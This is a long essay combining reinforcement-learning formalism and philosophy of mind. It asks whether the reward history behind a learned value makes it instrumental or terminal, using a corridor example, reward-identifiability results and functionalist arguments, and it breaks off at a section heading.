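# Whether the Origin of a Learned Value Is a Fact About the Agent When Nothing Observable Depends on It

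## The question, and what it means for two agents to be equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numbers, called rewards, that it receives while acting. Many such programs also learn to estimate how good each situation is, and they choose what to do next by comparing these estimates. Each estimate is a single number, which can be high because reward arrives in that situation or because the situation tends to lead to another where reward arrives. The number can be the same in both cases.

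Two programs can therefore finish training with the same stored estimates and the same behaviour, even though the trainer rewarded the first for reaching a certain situation and the second only for what came afterwards. We would naturally say that the first program values the situation as an end and the second values it as a means, but it is unclear what would make this true if nothing either program does, or ever would do, depends on the difference. The difference might be a real fact about the two programs that lies in their past, or it might be a description that an observer supplies after reading the training logs.

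According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), writers on AI risk discuss how instrumental goals (those pursued as means to other ends) emerge, grow and might be reduced, while "leaving their ontology largely unexamined". That is, they rarely ask what kind of thing these goals are.

### States, rewards and the critic

Reinforcement learning is usually described as a series of steps. At each step, the learning program, or agent, is in some *state*, a description of its situation. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (often zero, sometimes negative) and enters a new state. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses tic-tac-toe as an example. The states are boards, the actions are the moves open to the player of the O's, and the reward is one point for a win, zero for a draw and minus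 one for a loss. Nearly every move in the game brings no reward, so an agent that considered only the next reward would have no basis for choosing until the last move. It therefore needs some measure of where a position leads.

That measure is the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 one step after that. The *critic* is the part of the agent that estimates the value of each state. A *cached value* is a stored estimate that the agent uses without working out again what the state leads to.

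An agent could learn values by waiting for the end of an episode (one run from a start to a finish) and adding up what it received. *Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest version, in which the agent makes one correction after every step:

V(S) ← V(S) + α × (R + γV(S′) − V(S))

Here S is the state the agent has just left, S′ is the state it has just entered, R is the reward it received in between, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The agent takes its current estimate for S′, discounts it, adds the reward, and moves its estimate for S part of the way towards that sum. The quantity in the outer brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how far off the old estimate was. An end state has value 0 by definition. The chapter compares the update to a driver who expected a thirty-minute trip home but is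 stuck in a jam after twenty-five minutes and now expects to need another twenty-five. The driver can use this later estimate to raise the one for "leaving the office" towards fifty minutes immediately, without first getting home. Over many episodes, these corrections pass credit for a reward backwards, one state at a time, to the states that led to it.

The same formula explains why a learned value contains no record of its sources. The correction depends on R + γV(S′) only as a sum. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 followed by a worthless state gives 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 followed by a state worth 1. Once the agent has used the sum to update V(S), nobody can recover the two terms from V(S). Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call such a value "a bottleneck on the information exposed", because it measures how good an action is without capturing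 how or why. They prove a limited version of this with a fork from which two routes both lead to a reward of 2. The value at the fork is 2 whichever route the agent will take, so nobody can infer the route from the value.

Their proof considers only one value on its own and relies on a tie between the routes. Someone who has the whole critic and knows which state follows which can sometimes recover the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the current value. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses this step.

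### Means, ends and where a value came from

A thing has *instrumental value* for an agent if the agent values it because of what it leads to, and *terminal value* if the agent values it as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces the distinction through Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, though her choice is the same in both. One could find out which is true by asking her, for example, or by offering her a pill with the same health benefits and seeing what she has for dinner. Trained agents are a harder case because there may be no such check that can tell the two kinds of value apart.

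The literature on AI risk uses the same pair of ideas. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a goal instrumental when the agent does not value it directly and pursues it only for the sake of another goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes "intrinsification", a process by which a means becomes an end, and considers it feasible in AI agents that keep adapting after training. The result is a *terminalized goal*, which the agent first acquired as a means and now pursues as an end. This definition presupposes that at any moment there is a fact about whether a goal is a means or an end. If there is no such fact, it is unclear what a search for terminalized goals is looking for.

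*Reward provenance* is a separate notion, meaning which rewards, received where, caused a learned value to be what it is. This is a historical fact that one could determine from a complete training log. Two agents can differ in reward provenance, but it is an open question whether that difference amounts to a difference between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end.

Aronowitz notes that reward and learned value correspond loosely to intrinsic and instrumental value. Ordering an ice cream, for example, has a high learned value but brings little reward, since the benefit comes with the eating. She also argues that the match is incomplete, because the way an agent divides the world into states carries some of its values too. This formal distinction doesn't settle the question, because a trained agent need not contain the reward signal. The *reward channel*, meaning whatever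 delivers reward during learning, may be part of the agent, as with the reward circuits in an animal's brain, or part of its surroundings, as when a programmer's script computes a score. If such a script is removed, the critic remains, with one number per state.

### The corridor example

A corridor has three rooms in a row, and room 3 has an exit from the building. Two agents learn the values of the rooms by temporal-difference learning with a discount factor of 0.9, and both start with estimates of 0.

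In training, the *end-reward agent* repeatedly walks through rooms 1, 2 and 3 and then leaves. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving room 3 and nothing before that. The *room-reward agent* starts and ends each training episode in a single room, where it receives a reward of 0.81 in room 1, 0.9 in room 2 or 1 in room 3.

With a step size of 1, the end-reward agent's critic takes three walks to settle. On the first walk, only room 3 changes, from 0 to 1. On the second, room 2 rises to 0.9, and on the third, room 1 rises to 0.81. The room-reward agent needs only one episode in each room, because nothing follows the reward and the room's value is therefore just the reward. A smaller step size slows both agents' learning but doesn't change the values they reach. Learning stops only when the stored value in every room equals the reward plus the discounted next value, and for each agent exactly one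 set of values meets that condition.

| Room | End-reward agent: reward + 0.9 × next value | Room-reward agent: reward + 0.9 × next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

Both agents receive 1 in room 3, so their rewards differ only in rooms 1 and 2. The end-reward agent never received any reward in those two rooms, whereas the room-reward agent received the full amount that its critic now stores for each.

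After training, learning is off and both agents follow the same rule: move to the adjacent room with the highest stored value, or leave by the exit if no adjacent room has a higher value than the current one. From room 1, either agent goes to room 2, then to room 3, then out. From room 2, either agent goes to room 3 rather than room 1. The two agents take the same path from any given starting room.

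An agent can keep a record of what lay behind its values, but it has to do so during training. Yau and colleagues have the agent update a "belief map" alongside its values. This second table records how often the agent expects to visit each state from now on, with later visits discounted. In the corridor, the end-reward agent's map for room 1 would contain 1 visit to room 1, 0.9 to room 2 and 0.81 to room 3. The room-reward agent's map for room 1 would contain 1 visit to room 1 and none to the others. Multiplying the visits by the rewards available in each training regime gives 0.81 for both maps. (Yau and colleagues prove that the map and values stay consistent if both start at zero, but this guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks with random starting weights.) Agents with belief maps would therefore still differ in the maps they store, whereas the corridor agents store only the three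 numbers.

Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning a reward function from people's choices can produce rewards like the room-reward agent's, which are exactly the end-reward agent's values. Suppose people compare single steps by the reward plus the value of the state each step leads to, while the method assumes they compare by reward alone. Then, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward differs from the true value function only by a constant.

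Training an agent on such a reward can go badly, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. The route to a large but infrequent reward passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. If the learned reward is positive in that state, the best policy under it is to stay there forever, which is the worst possible result under the human's own reward function. Treating a means as an end changes behaviour in this example, but not in the corridor, because each of the room-reward agent's training episodes ended before the agent could receive a second reward. Marklund and colleagues also stipulate which goals are terminal by writing them into the human's reward function. This is reasonable for their problem, but it leaves open what would make a goal terminal for the trained agent itself.

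### Five levels of equivalence

"The same agent with a different history" can mean several things, and the answer may depend on which one is meant. The table lists five levels of equivalence, each stricter than the one above it.

| Level | What the two agents share | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour in training situations | Behaviour anywhere else, for example in a side room that neither agent has met |
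| 2 | Behaviour in all situations, with learning off | The critic: stored values of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same walk as 0.81, 0.9 and 1 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the same critic | How each agent gets the numbers: one may look them up while the other computes them from a model of the corridor |
| 4 | The same parameters and computation | The learning rule and the reward channel, and so what each agent would learn next |
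| 5 | Level 4, plus the same learning rule and reward channel | Only the past |

Identical critics and identical behaviour, as in the corridor example, establish only level 3 equivalence. Two neural networks can assign the same value to every state but compute it differently, and a researcher who examined them might find that one represents the exit when it evaluates room 1 while the other does not. That finding would describe how the two networks are built now, and it would not help distinguish networks that also match internally.

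The corridor agents also match at level 4, provided that each consists only of the same three-entry table and movement rule. They don't match at level 5 as long as each stays connected to its own reward channel. Suppose that learning is turned back on and someone walks both agents from room 1 to the exit many times. The end-reward agent receives 1 at the exit, as its critic predicts, so its values don't change. The room-reward agent's channel gives a reward in every room, and now one room follows another, so its values rise towards 1 in room 3, 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 in room 2 and 0.81 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.43 in room 1. This reverses its ranking of the rooms, so if it went back to following its own movement rule, it would turn round and head for room 1.

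Level 5 removes this difference by giving both agents the same kind of channel, say one that gives a reward of 1 at the exit, and the same learning rule, step size and discount factor. They then stay identical as long as they have the same experiences and, if the algorithm uses randomness, the same random draws. If the rewards stop altogether, both tables fall to zero through the same intermediate values. Many deep reinforcement-learning systems also keep learning from a replay buffer, which is a store of old transitions. At level 5 the buffers must match too, because a buffer is a part of the past that the agent still has.

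In the remaining case, one agent's 0.81 came from a reward in room 1 and the other's came from a reward at the far end of the corridor. No experiment on the agents themselves, with learning on or off, can tell them apart. This is the hardest form of the question, and evidence that agents matching only at level 3 differ does not apply to it.

Whether level 4 already compares whole agents depends on what counts as part of the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats a system as an agent if its policy would change were its actions to have different effects on the world. A policy generally will not adapt once learning is switched off, so the paper counts the training process as an agent but, in general, not the frozen policy alone. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) does count the frozen system as an agent, because its outputs still result from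 the right kind of learning. If *Discovering Agents* is right, a comparison at level 4 leaves out part of what makes the system an agent.

### Three views and a fourth possibility

On the *functionalist view*, what an agent values depends only on the role its states play now. Two agents that are equivalent at level 5 therefore value the same things in the same way, even if their trainers rewarded different things.

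On the *counterfactual-dependence view*, a value is instrumental if the agent would stop holding it once someone cut its link to a further end. This test applies whether or not anyone ever cuts the link.

According to the *causal-history view*, the learning or selection that produced a value determines what the value is for. Butlin takes a position of this type about goals in general. On Butlin's position, a reinforcement learner has goals, but a program that learned by supervised imitation to copy its every move does not.

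A cached value may also be neither instrumental nor terminal. Valuing something as a means may require an agent to represent one thing as leading to another, and valuing something as an end may require more than a high number in a table. Three stored numbers that steer a walk might be closer to a habit. Butlin's account allows this, since he distinguishes having a goal in his sense from the goal-directed behaviour that psychologists contrast with habit. If a cached value is neither, the end-reward agent does not value room 1 as a means and the room-reward agent does not value it as an end, so it is a mistake to choose between the two descriptions for agents this simple.

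## Formal results: what a value function reveals about its rewards

A single stored value is not enough to identify its sources. Someone who has a complete and exact critic and knows enough about the training can work out the rewards, because the values of neighbouring states constrain one another.

### Working backwards from the critic

Once temporal-difference learning has settled, the value of each state equals the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation:

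V(s) = E[R] + γE[V(S′)]

Here E stands for an average over the actions the policy may take and the states that may follow. Moving one term across gives the reward:

E[R] = V(s) − γE[V(S′)]

Computing the right-hand side requires the exact critic, the policy, the discount factor and the environment's *dynamics*, the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. In the corridor, the answer depends on the dynamics one assumes.

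| Room | Stored value | Reward, assuming full walks | Reward, assuming one-room episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 | 0.81 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

The third column is correct for the end-reward agent and the fourth for the room-reward agent, but nobody could tell from the critic alone which column to use. Other training regimes also fit the same three numbers. If episodes had ended in rooms 1 and 2 half the time and otherwise continued to the next room, the rewards would have been 0.405, 0.45 and 1.

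The calculation finds the rewards that would leave this critic unchanged if learning continued in the assumed environment. These are the rewards the agent received only if the assumption about its training is right. If we apply the calculation to the room-reward agent as it now walks the full corridor, we get 0, 0 and 1, but the agent received 0.81 in room 1 and 0.9 in room 2.

The corridor example therefore depends heavily on the two agents' training having differed in more than when rewards arrived. If both agents had learned in the same environment, with the same policy and discount factor, until their critics were exact, identical critics would imply identical average rewards in every state. One agent could not then have received its reward in room 1 and the other only at the exit.

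### Reward changes that leave values or behaviour the same

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study programs that infer a reward function from data such as a person's behaviour. Assuming the dynamics and discount factor are known, they work out which changes to the reward function each kind of data could not reveal, even in unlimited amounts.

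Two of the objects they consider are closely related to the critic. The *Q-function* gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average.

Rewards can change in only one way without changing the Q-function, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution over next states. For example, suppose a door opens onto a left room or a right room with equal probability. One trainer gives a reward of 1 whichever room the agent enters, and another gives 2 for the left room and nothing for the right. Going through the door brings an average reward of 1 with either trainer, so it has the same Q-value. Applying the Bellman calculation again, this time separately for each action, proves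 that no other change is possible, because the average rewards and the Q-function determine each other. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute and the Q-function identifies them exactly. If they depend only on the state, the state values under a known policy are enough to identify them.

Redistributing rewards can affect what an agent learns once the dynamics change. If the door jams and always opens onto the left room, the first trainer's agent will receive 1 each time and the second trainer's agent 2. A trainer who gave 101 for the left room and −99 for the right would also have produced the same Q-value before the door jammed. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function can have any average rewards in the new environment and still match every Q-value in the old one. Two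 agents with identical Q-functions could therefore learn completely different things after such a change, provided each was still connected to its own reward channel.

Advantages are compatible with a second kind of change, *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999 as a safe way to give a learner extra encouragement. The trainer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for end states. Each move from s to s′ then earns an additional γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three rooms, the end-reward agent's rewards change as follows:

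| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Room 2 to room 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Room 3 to the exit | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

An agent with these rewards earns something for each step towards the exit and nothing for leaving. Its best policy is nevertheless the same as before. The values of the rooms fall by exactly their potentials, from 0.81, 0.9 and 1 to 0.81, 0.4 and 0, and within each room every action loses the same amount. In room 2, for instance, going forward is better than going back by 0.171 both before and after shaping. (The agent does have to compare actions. The corridor agents' own rule, which compares the values of adjacent rooms, would send it from room 2 back to room 1.)

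The results of Skalse and colleagues form a ladder:

| What one knows exactly | Changes of reward that make no difference to it |
|---|---|
| Q-function | Redistribution over next states |
| Advantages | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| A policy that picks better actions more often, by a known formula based on advantages | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Every optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions, including both of the above and doubling every reward |

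So a shaped agent and an unshaped one can behave identically in all situations even though their trainers rewarded different steps. They are equivalent only at level 2, because their critics differ.

The room-reward agent's rewards are not a shaped version of the end-reward agent's. With potential shaping, the added rewards bring no net gain over any loop through the environment, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it earns on the way out. The room-reward agent's channel gives a reward in each room whichever way the agent is heading, so the agent gains reward by going back and forth. It would therefore turn round if learning resumed in the full corridor, whereas a shaped agent would still leave.

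### Shaping rewards and starting values

A stored value can come from rewards, or a programmer can write it into the critic before learning begins. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) proves that, for some purposes, setting initial values this way is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

The note compares two learners that use Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. After each action, Q-learning moves that action's Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The first learner starts from some table of Q-values and receives both ordinary and shaping rewards. The second receives only the ordinary rewards, but each of its starting Q-values is higher than the first learner's by the potential of the state. Wiewiora's first theorem is that if both learners have the same experiences,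 they make the same corrections to their Q-values at every step.

The proof is by induction. Write each Q-value as its starting value Q₀ plus the total change so far, Δ. Before any learning, Δ is zero for both learners. Now suppose the changes have matched up to some point, and both learners take action a in state s, receive the ordinary reward r and arrive in s′. The first learner's next error is

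r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The second learner's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum. The two expressions are therefore equal, so the learners make the same correction and their changes still match.

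The corridor illustrates the proof, again with potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1, and now with a step size of 1 and a reward of 1 at the exit. The shaped learner starts with all its Q-values at 0, and the other starts with its Q-values set to the potentials. On the first walk, both learners raise the value of going forward by 0.45 in room 1 and 0.4 in room 2, and leave it unchanged in room 3. On the second walk, both raise the room 1 value by another 0.36. The shaped learner's final values for the three forward moves are 0.81, 0.4 and 0, and the other learner's are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

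Wiewiora's second theorem concerns behaviour. If a policy chooses actions based on the differences between the Q-values in a state, adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. Two learners with such a policy and the same experiences therefore have the same probability of taking each action next. Nearly all commonly used policies are of this type, including always taking the best action, taking it most of the time and otherwise acting at random, and choosing by the exponential softmax formula.

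An observer could therefore watch both agents throughout learning and find no difference in behaviour, but would be wrong to conclude that they had the same critic, because their tables differ by the potential of each state. The match in behaviour also depends on each learner keeping its own reward channel. If all rewards stopped after training, the second learner would have to lower its value for leaving room 3 from 1 to 0, whereas the first learner's value is already 0.

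Suppose the programmer sets the potentials to 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the values that the end-reward agent's critic reaches after training. The second learner then starts with these values for the forward moves, and walking to the exit never changes them. Inverting the Bellman equation for the full corridor gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, which are the rewards the learner receives. But those rewards did not cause its values, because the programmer wrote the values in. The calculation can therefore get the rewards right without establishing reward provenance.

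### Recovering what the agent expected to happen

Yau and colleagues argue that in ordinary reinforcement learning, it is impossible to recover what an agent was trying to bring about, as distinct from its rewards, if one starts only after training. At their fork, both routes have a Q-value of 2, so two agents with the same Q-values may break the tie differently, one going left and the other right. A method that takes only the Q-function as input gives the same answer for both agents, so it must be wrong about at least one.

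This proof is limited because it depends on a tie. If the route on the right were worth 1.9, anyone with the Q-function and the dynamics could find the agent's route by following the highest-valued action from state to state. One referee raised a similar objection in the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. The referee read the theorem as a single counterexample, which shows that recovery sometimes fails, and doubted that it ruled out recovery in general. The same referee asked what the proposed method offered beyond running the trained policy forward and recording which states it visits. Both points seem right to me as criticisms of the proof.

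Running the policy forward can also mislead, because it shows where the agent goes in the environment used for the run, which may not be the one it learned from. In the full corridor, the room-reward agent visits all three rooms, but in training it never went from one room to another, so its value for room 1 did not come from anything in rooms 2 or 3. The forward run therefore gives the wrong account of how the value arose, even though there is no tie. The corridor supports the conclusion of Yau and colleagues in a case that their proof doesn't cover. The meta-review of their paper identifies such a mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment as a major assumption that the paper should have made clear at the outset and tested in realistic settings.

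The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is the belief map, the table of expected future visits that the agent learns alongside its values. For state values, the update is

M(S) ← M(S) + α × (1_S + γM(S′) − M(S))

M(S) is a list with one entry per state, and 1_S has 1 in the entry for the current state S and 0 everywhere else. The update rule is the temporal-difference update with 1_S in place of the reward. The Q-learning version has a list for each state and action, and its update uses the next action with the highest Q-value.

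Consistency can be proved by induction on the updates. The claim is that if the reward depends only on the state, multiplying each entry of M(S) by the reward in the corresponding state and summing gives V(S). This is true at the start, when M and V are both zero. If it is true before an update, multiplying both sides of the map's update by the rewards and summing turns 1_S into the reward R, M(S) into V(S) and M(S′) into V(S′), which leaves the update for V. So it is still true afterwards.

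With a step size of 1, the end-reward agent's map for room 1 of the corridor is (1, 0, 0) after the first walk, (1, 0.9, 0) after the second and (1, 0.9, 0.81) after the third. Multiplying each map's entries by the rewards 0, 0 and 1 and adding the results gives 0, 0 and 0.81, which are the critic's values for room 1 after the same walks. The map and the critic therefore agree during learning as well as at the end.

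Another NeurIPS referee asked whether anyone could use the maps to alter an agent's behaviour, since success would be evidence that they capture something real about the agent. In Yau and colleagues' method, the agent chooses by its Q-values alone, so deleting the map would not change its actions. The map is good evidence about how the values arose, but its lack of effect on behaviour makes it weaker evidence about what the agent is now aiming at.

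### Splitting a value by time and by type

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes general value functions, which predict the discounted total of any chosen outcome instead of reward. Each entry in a belief map is one of these predictions, where the outcome is being in a particular state.

A value estimate can also be split by when the rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) replaces the single value with a list of the next N expected rewards, plus a final entry for everything later, and proves that the list is equivalent to the ordinary estimate. For room 1, with each reward already discounted, the end-reward agent would store 0, 0 and 0.81, and the room-reward agent would store 0.81, 0 and 0. Both lists add up to 0.81. The lists distinguish the two agents more directly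 than a belief map, which requires a separate record of the rewards.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward by type. In their opening example, an agent in a racing game swerves, perhaps to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for hitting an obstacle. A single Q-value doesn't distinguish these reasons, so in their method the environment delivers a separate reward for each type, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. These Q-values add up to the overall Q-value.

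The components are accurate only if their updates are based on the right next action. HRA, an earlier method, updates each component as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that component. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component as if the agent will take the action with the highest total across all components. They prove that each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold.

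Their CliffWorld experiment shows what goes wrong otherwise. In this grid, an agent can fall off cliffs, meet a monster, collect gold or end the episode by reaching treasure. An agent trained with HRA stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its component for gold was high for every action except going up to the treasure, because it was calculated as if the agent would go back for the gold, which the agent never did. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method learned components close to the true values, which they could calculate exactly because the grid was small.

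A split by type still doesn't separate means from ends. The gold component can be high when the agent is many steps from any gold and its position is useful only for what it leads to. The designer also chooses the types. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Juozapaitis and colleagues separate the bonus for a safe landing from the shaping rewards for things such as low speed and closeness to the pad. Researchers can then see how much each contributes to a choice, but only because someone labelled the rewards before training.

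### How training loses the sources

All these methods have to be in place while the agent learns. Someone trying to reconstruct an ordinary agent's rewards after training faces several obstacles, including uncertainty about the training environment.

The discount factor matters as much as the dynamics. Someone who correctly assumed full walks but used a discount factor of 0.5 would infer rewards of 0.36, 0.4 and 1 from the corridor critic. The end-reward agent would then appear to have received rewards in rooms where it received none.

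Summing rewards from several sources before the agent receives them loses information in a different way. A reward of 0.81 might be 0.5 for tidiness plus 0.31 for speed, but even inverting the value function perfectly would recover only the 0.81, as would a complete log of the totals. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) write in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods for splitting a total into its sources either required prior knowledge of the environment or made the agent perform worse.

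The Bellman equation also holds only once learning has settled. After two walks, the end-reward agent's critic holds the values 0, 0.9 and 1. Using the equation to calculate the reward in room 1 from these values gives 0 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81, even though the agent received no penalty there.

Large systems use neural networks that only approximate the values, and inversion can magnify the errors. If each stored value is off by up to ε, the recovered reward may be off by up to (1 + γ)ε. That error is small when rewards and values are of similar size, as in the corridor, but values are often much larger than rewards. If an agent receives 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, every state has a value of 100. A 1% error in the values could then put the recovered reward off by almost 2, about twice the true reward.

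*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that observing an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward. This assumes that the agent pursues the same reward in each environment and adapts its policy to each one. A corridor agent with learning off would use the same three numbers in every new building, so its behaviour there would give no further evidence of where those numbers came from.

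### Failing to identify a fact

The formal results are consistent with there being a fact about a value's source even if nobody could ever recover it from the agent. Skalse and colleagues treat the true reward function as a hidden quantity and ask which data would determine it, so they assume that it exists. A proof that two reward functions produce the same Q-function shows only that we can't tell them apart from the Q-function. In the door example, one trainer rewarded only the left room. That remains true even if we can't infer it from the Q-values, and even if someone burned the training log.

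The remaining fact, though, is about reward provenance. We can conclude from it that the agent values something as an end only if we also assume that provenance helps determine what an agent values. To conclude instead that the two agents value the same things, we must assume that what an agent values depends only on how it is now. No theorem about value functions establishes either assumption.

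## Philosophical argument: only present function counts

The main philosophical reason to think that an agent's values depend only on how it is now is *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, much as a kidney is whatever filters the blood. The philosopher Ned Block illustrates this view in *What Is Functionalism* with a two-state machine that reads 1s and 0s and reports whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. If it reads a 1 in the first state, it outputs "Odd" and moves to the second. If it reads a 1 in the second, it outputs "Even" and moves back. Being in the first state is just responding to inputs in this way.

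Two such machines might both be in their first state, one after reading two 1s and the other after reading forty. Similarly, a functionalist about desire holds that two agents equivalent at level 5 have the same desires, even if their pasts differ. Functionalists disagree about agents equivalent only at lower levels, because they disagree about which roles matter.

### Versions of functionalism about desire

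Daniel Dennett's version starts with the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if this method is useful for predicting its behaviour.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that desires are as real as other patterns, and not a mere convenience for observers. His examples are pictures of 900 black or white dots, made by a program that draws five black bars and adds varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If describing the picture as five bars plus a list of exceptions takes fewer, the bars are a real pattern, whether or not anyone notices them. In the same way, desires are real if attributing them lets us predict behaviour with much less work than tracking every physical detail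 would take.

Two different patterns may fit the same behaviour. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella. Both schemes predict well over the long run, but they sometimes disagree, even on important matters, and each man dismisses his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one scheme right. In a footnote he says the same about two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors.

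Interpreters could have a similar dispute about the corridor agents. Suppose someone bricks up the exit. With learning off, both agents still walk from room 1 to room 3 and get no further. One interpreter might say that they want to leave the building and are making a mistake. Another might say that they want to reach room 3, and that leaving is only what they do when no neighbouring room is better. If Dennett is right, there may be no answer about which interpreter is right. But each interpretation fits the end-reward agent and the room-reward agent equally well.

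Another version leaves out the interpreter and identifies a desire with what the agent would do in each possible situation. This is close to behaviourism and faces a well-known objection from Chisholm and Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if she recognises it as ice cream and has no stronger reason to refuse it. Her behaviour therefore depends on her other mental states as well as the desire, so we can't define the desire by behaviour alone.

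The third version answers this objection by including those other states in the role. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the simplest form identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computer, which are implicitly defined by a table of inputs and outputs. On this version, two agents that behave identically can still want different things if they process information differently.

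### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine to show that very different internal processing can produce the same behaviour. A person converses with it by typing for an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

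When the person types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything the person might type, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that the same method could in principle control a robot's entire behaviour, because an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time.

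Block accepts that Martians with internal processes very different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor for intelligence, and admits that he can't say what the necessary "richness" consists of. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, not its internal processes. If that is right, Block's example fails to show that processing matters.

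Block's subject is intelligence, but we can build a similar case for values. A third corridor agent could store no values, only three instructions: from room 1 go to room 2, from room 2 go to room 3, from room 3 leave. It would be equivalent to the other two agents at level 2. A functionalist who considers only inputs and outputs, or an interpreter who follows Dennett, must say that it values whatever the other two value. A functionalist who considers internal roles can deny this, because nothing in the third agent estimates or compares how good the rooms are.

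| Version of functionalism | The end-reward and room-reward agents | Either of them and the instruction-following agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of behaviour | Same values, though there may be no single correct account of them | Same values |
| Input-output role | Same values | Same values |
| Internal computational role | Same values if the reward channel is outside the agent | Different, because one has an internal state that the other lacks |

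The condition about the reward channel matters because a state's internal role includes how further inputs would change it. Both corridor agents would update their tables by the same formula. If rewards come from a programmer's script, they are inputs, and the two agents would respond identically to identical inputs. If the channel is part of the agent, the two are different machines, since only one of them generates a reward on entering room 1. At level 5 the channels match too, so both agents get the same verdict under every version, just as a duplicate formed by chance, such as Swampman, would get the same verdict as the original.

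Functionalists who think that only present function counts can use just part of Block's argument. Block says that all the intelligence his machine displays belongs to its programmers, and compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. This explanation relies partly on where the machine's replies came from. These functionalists must rely instead on how little the machine does with its list of replies, which would be the same if nobody had written it.

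### Motives that outlive their origins

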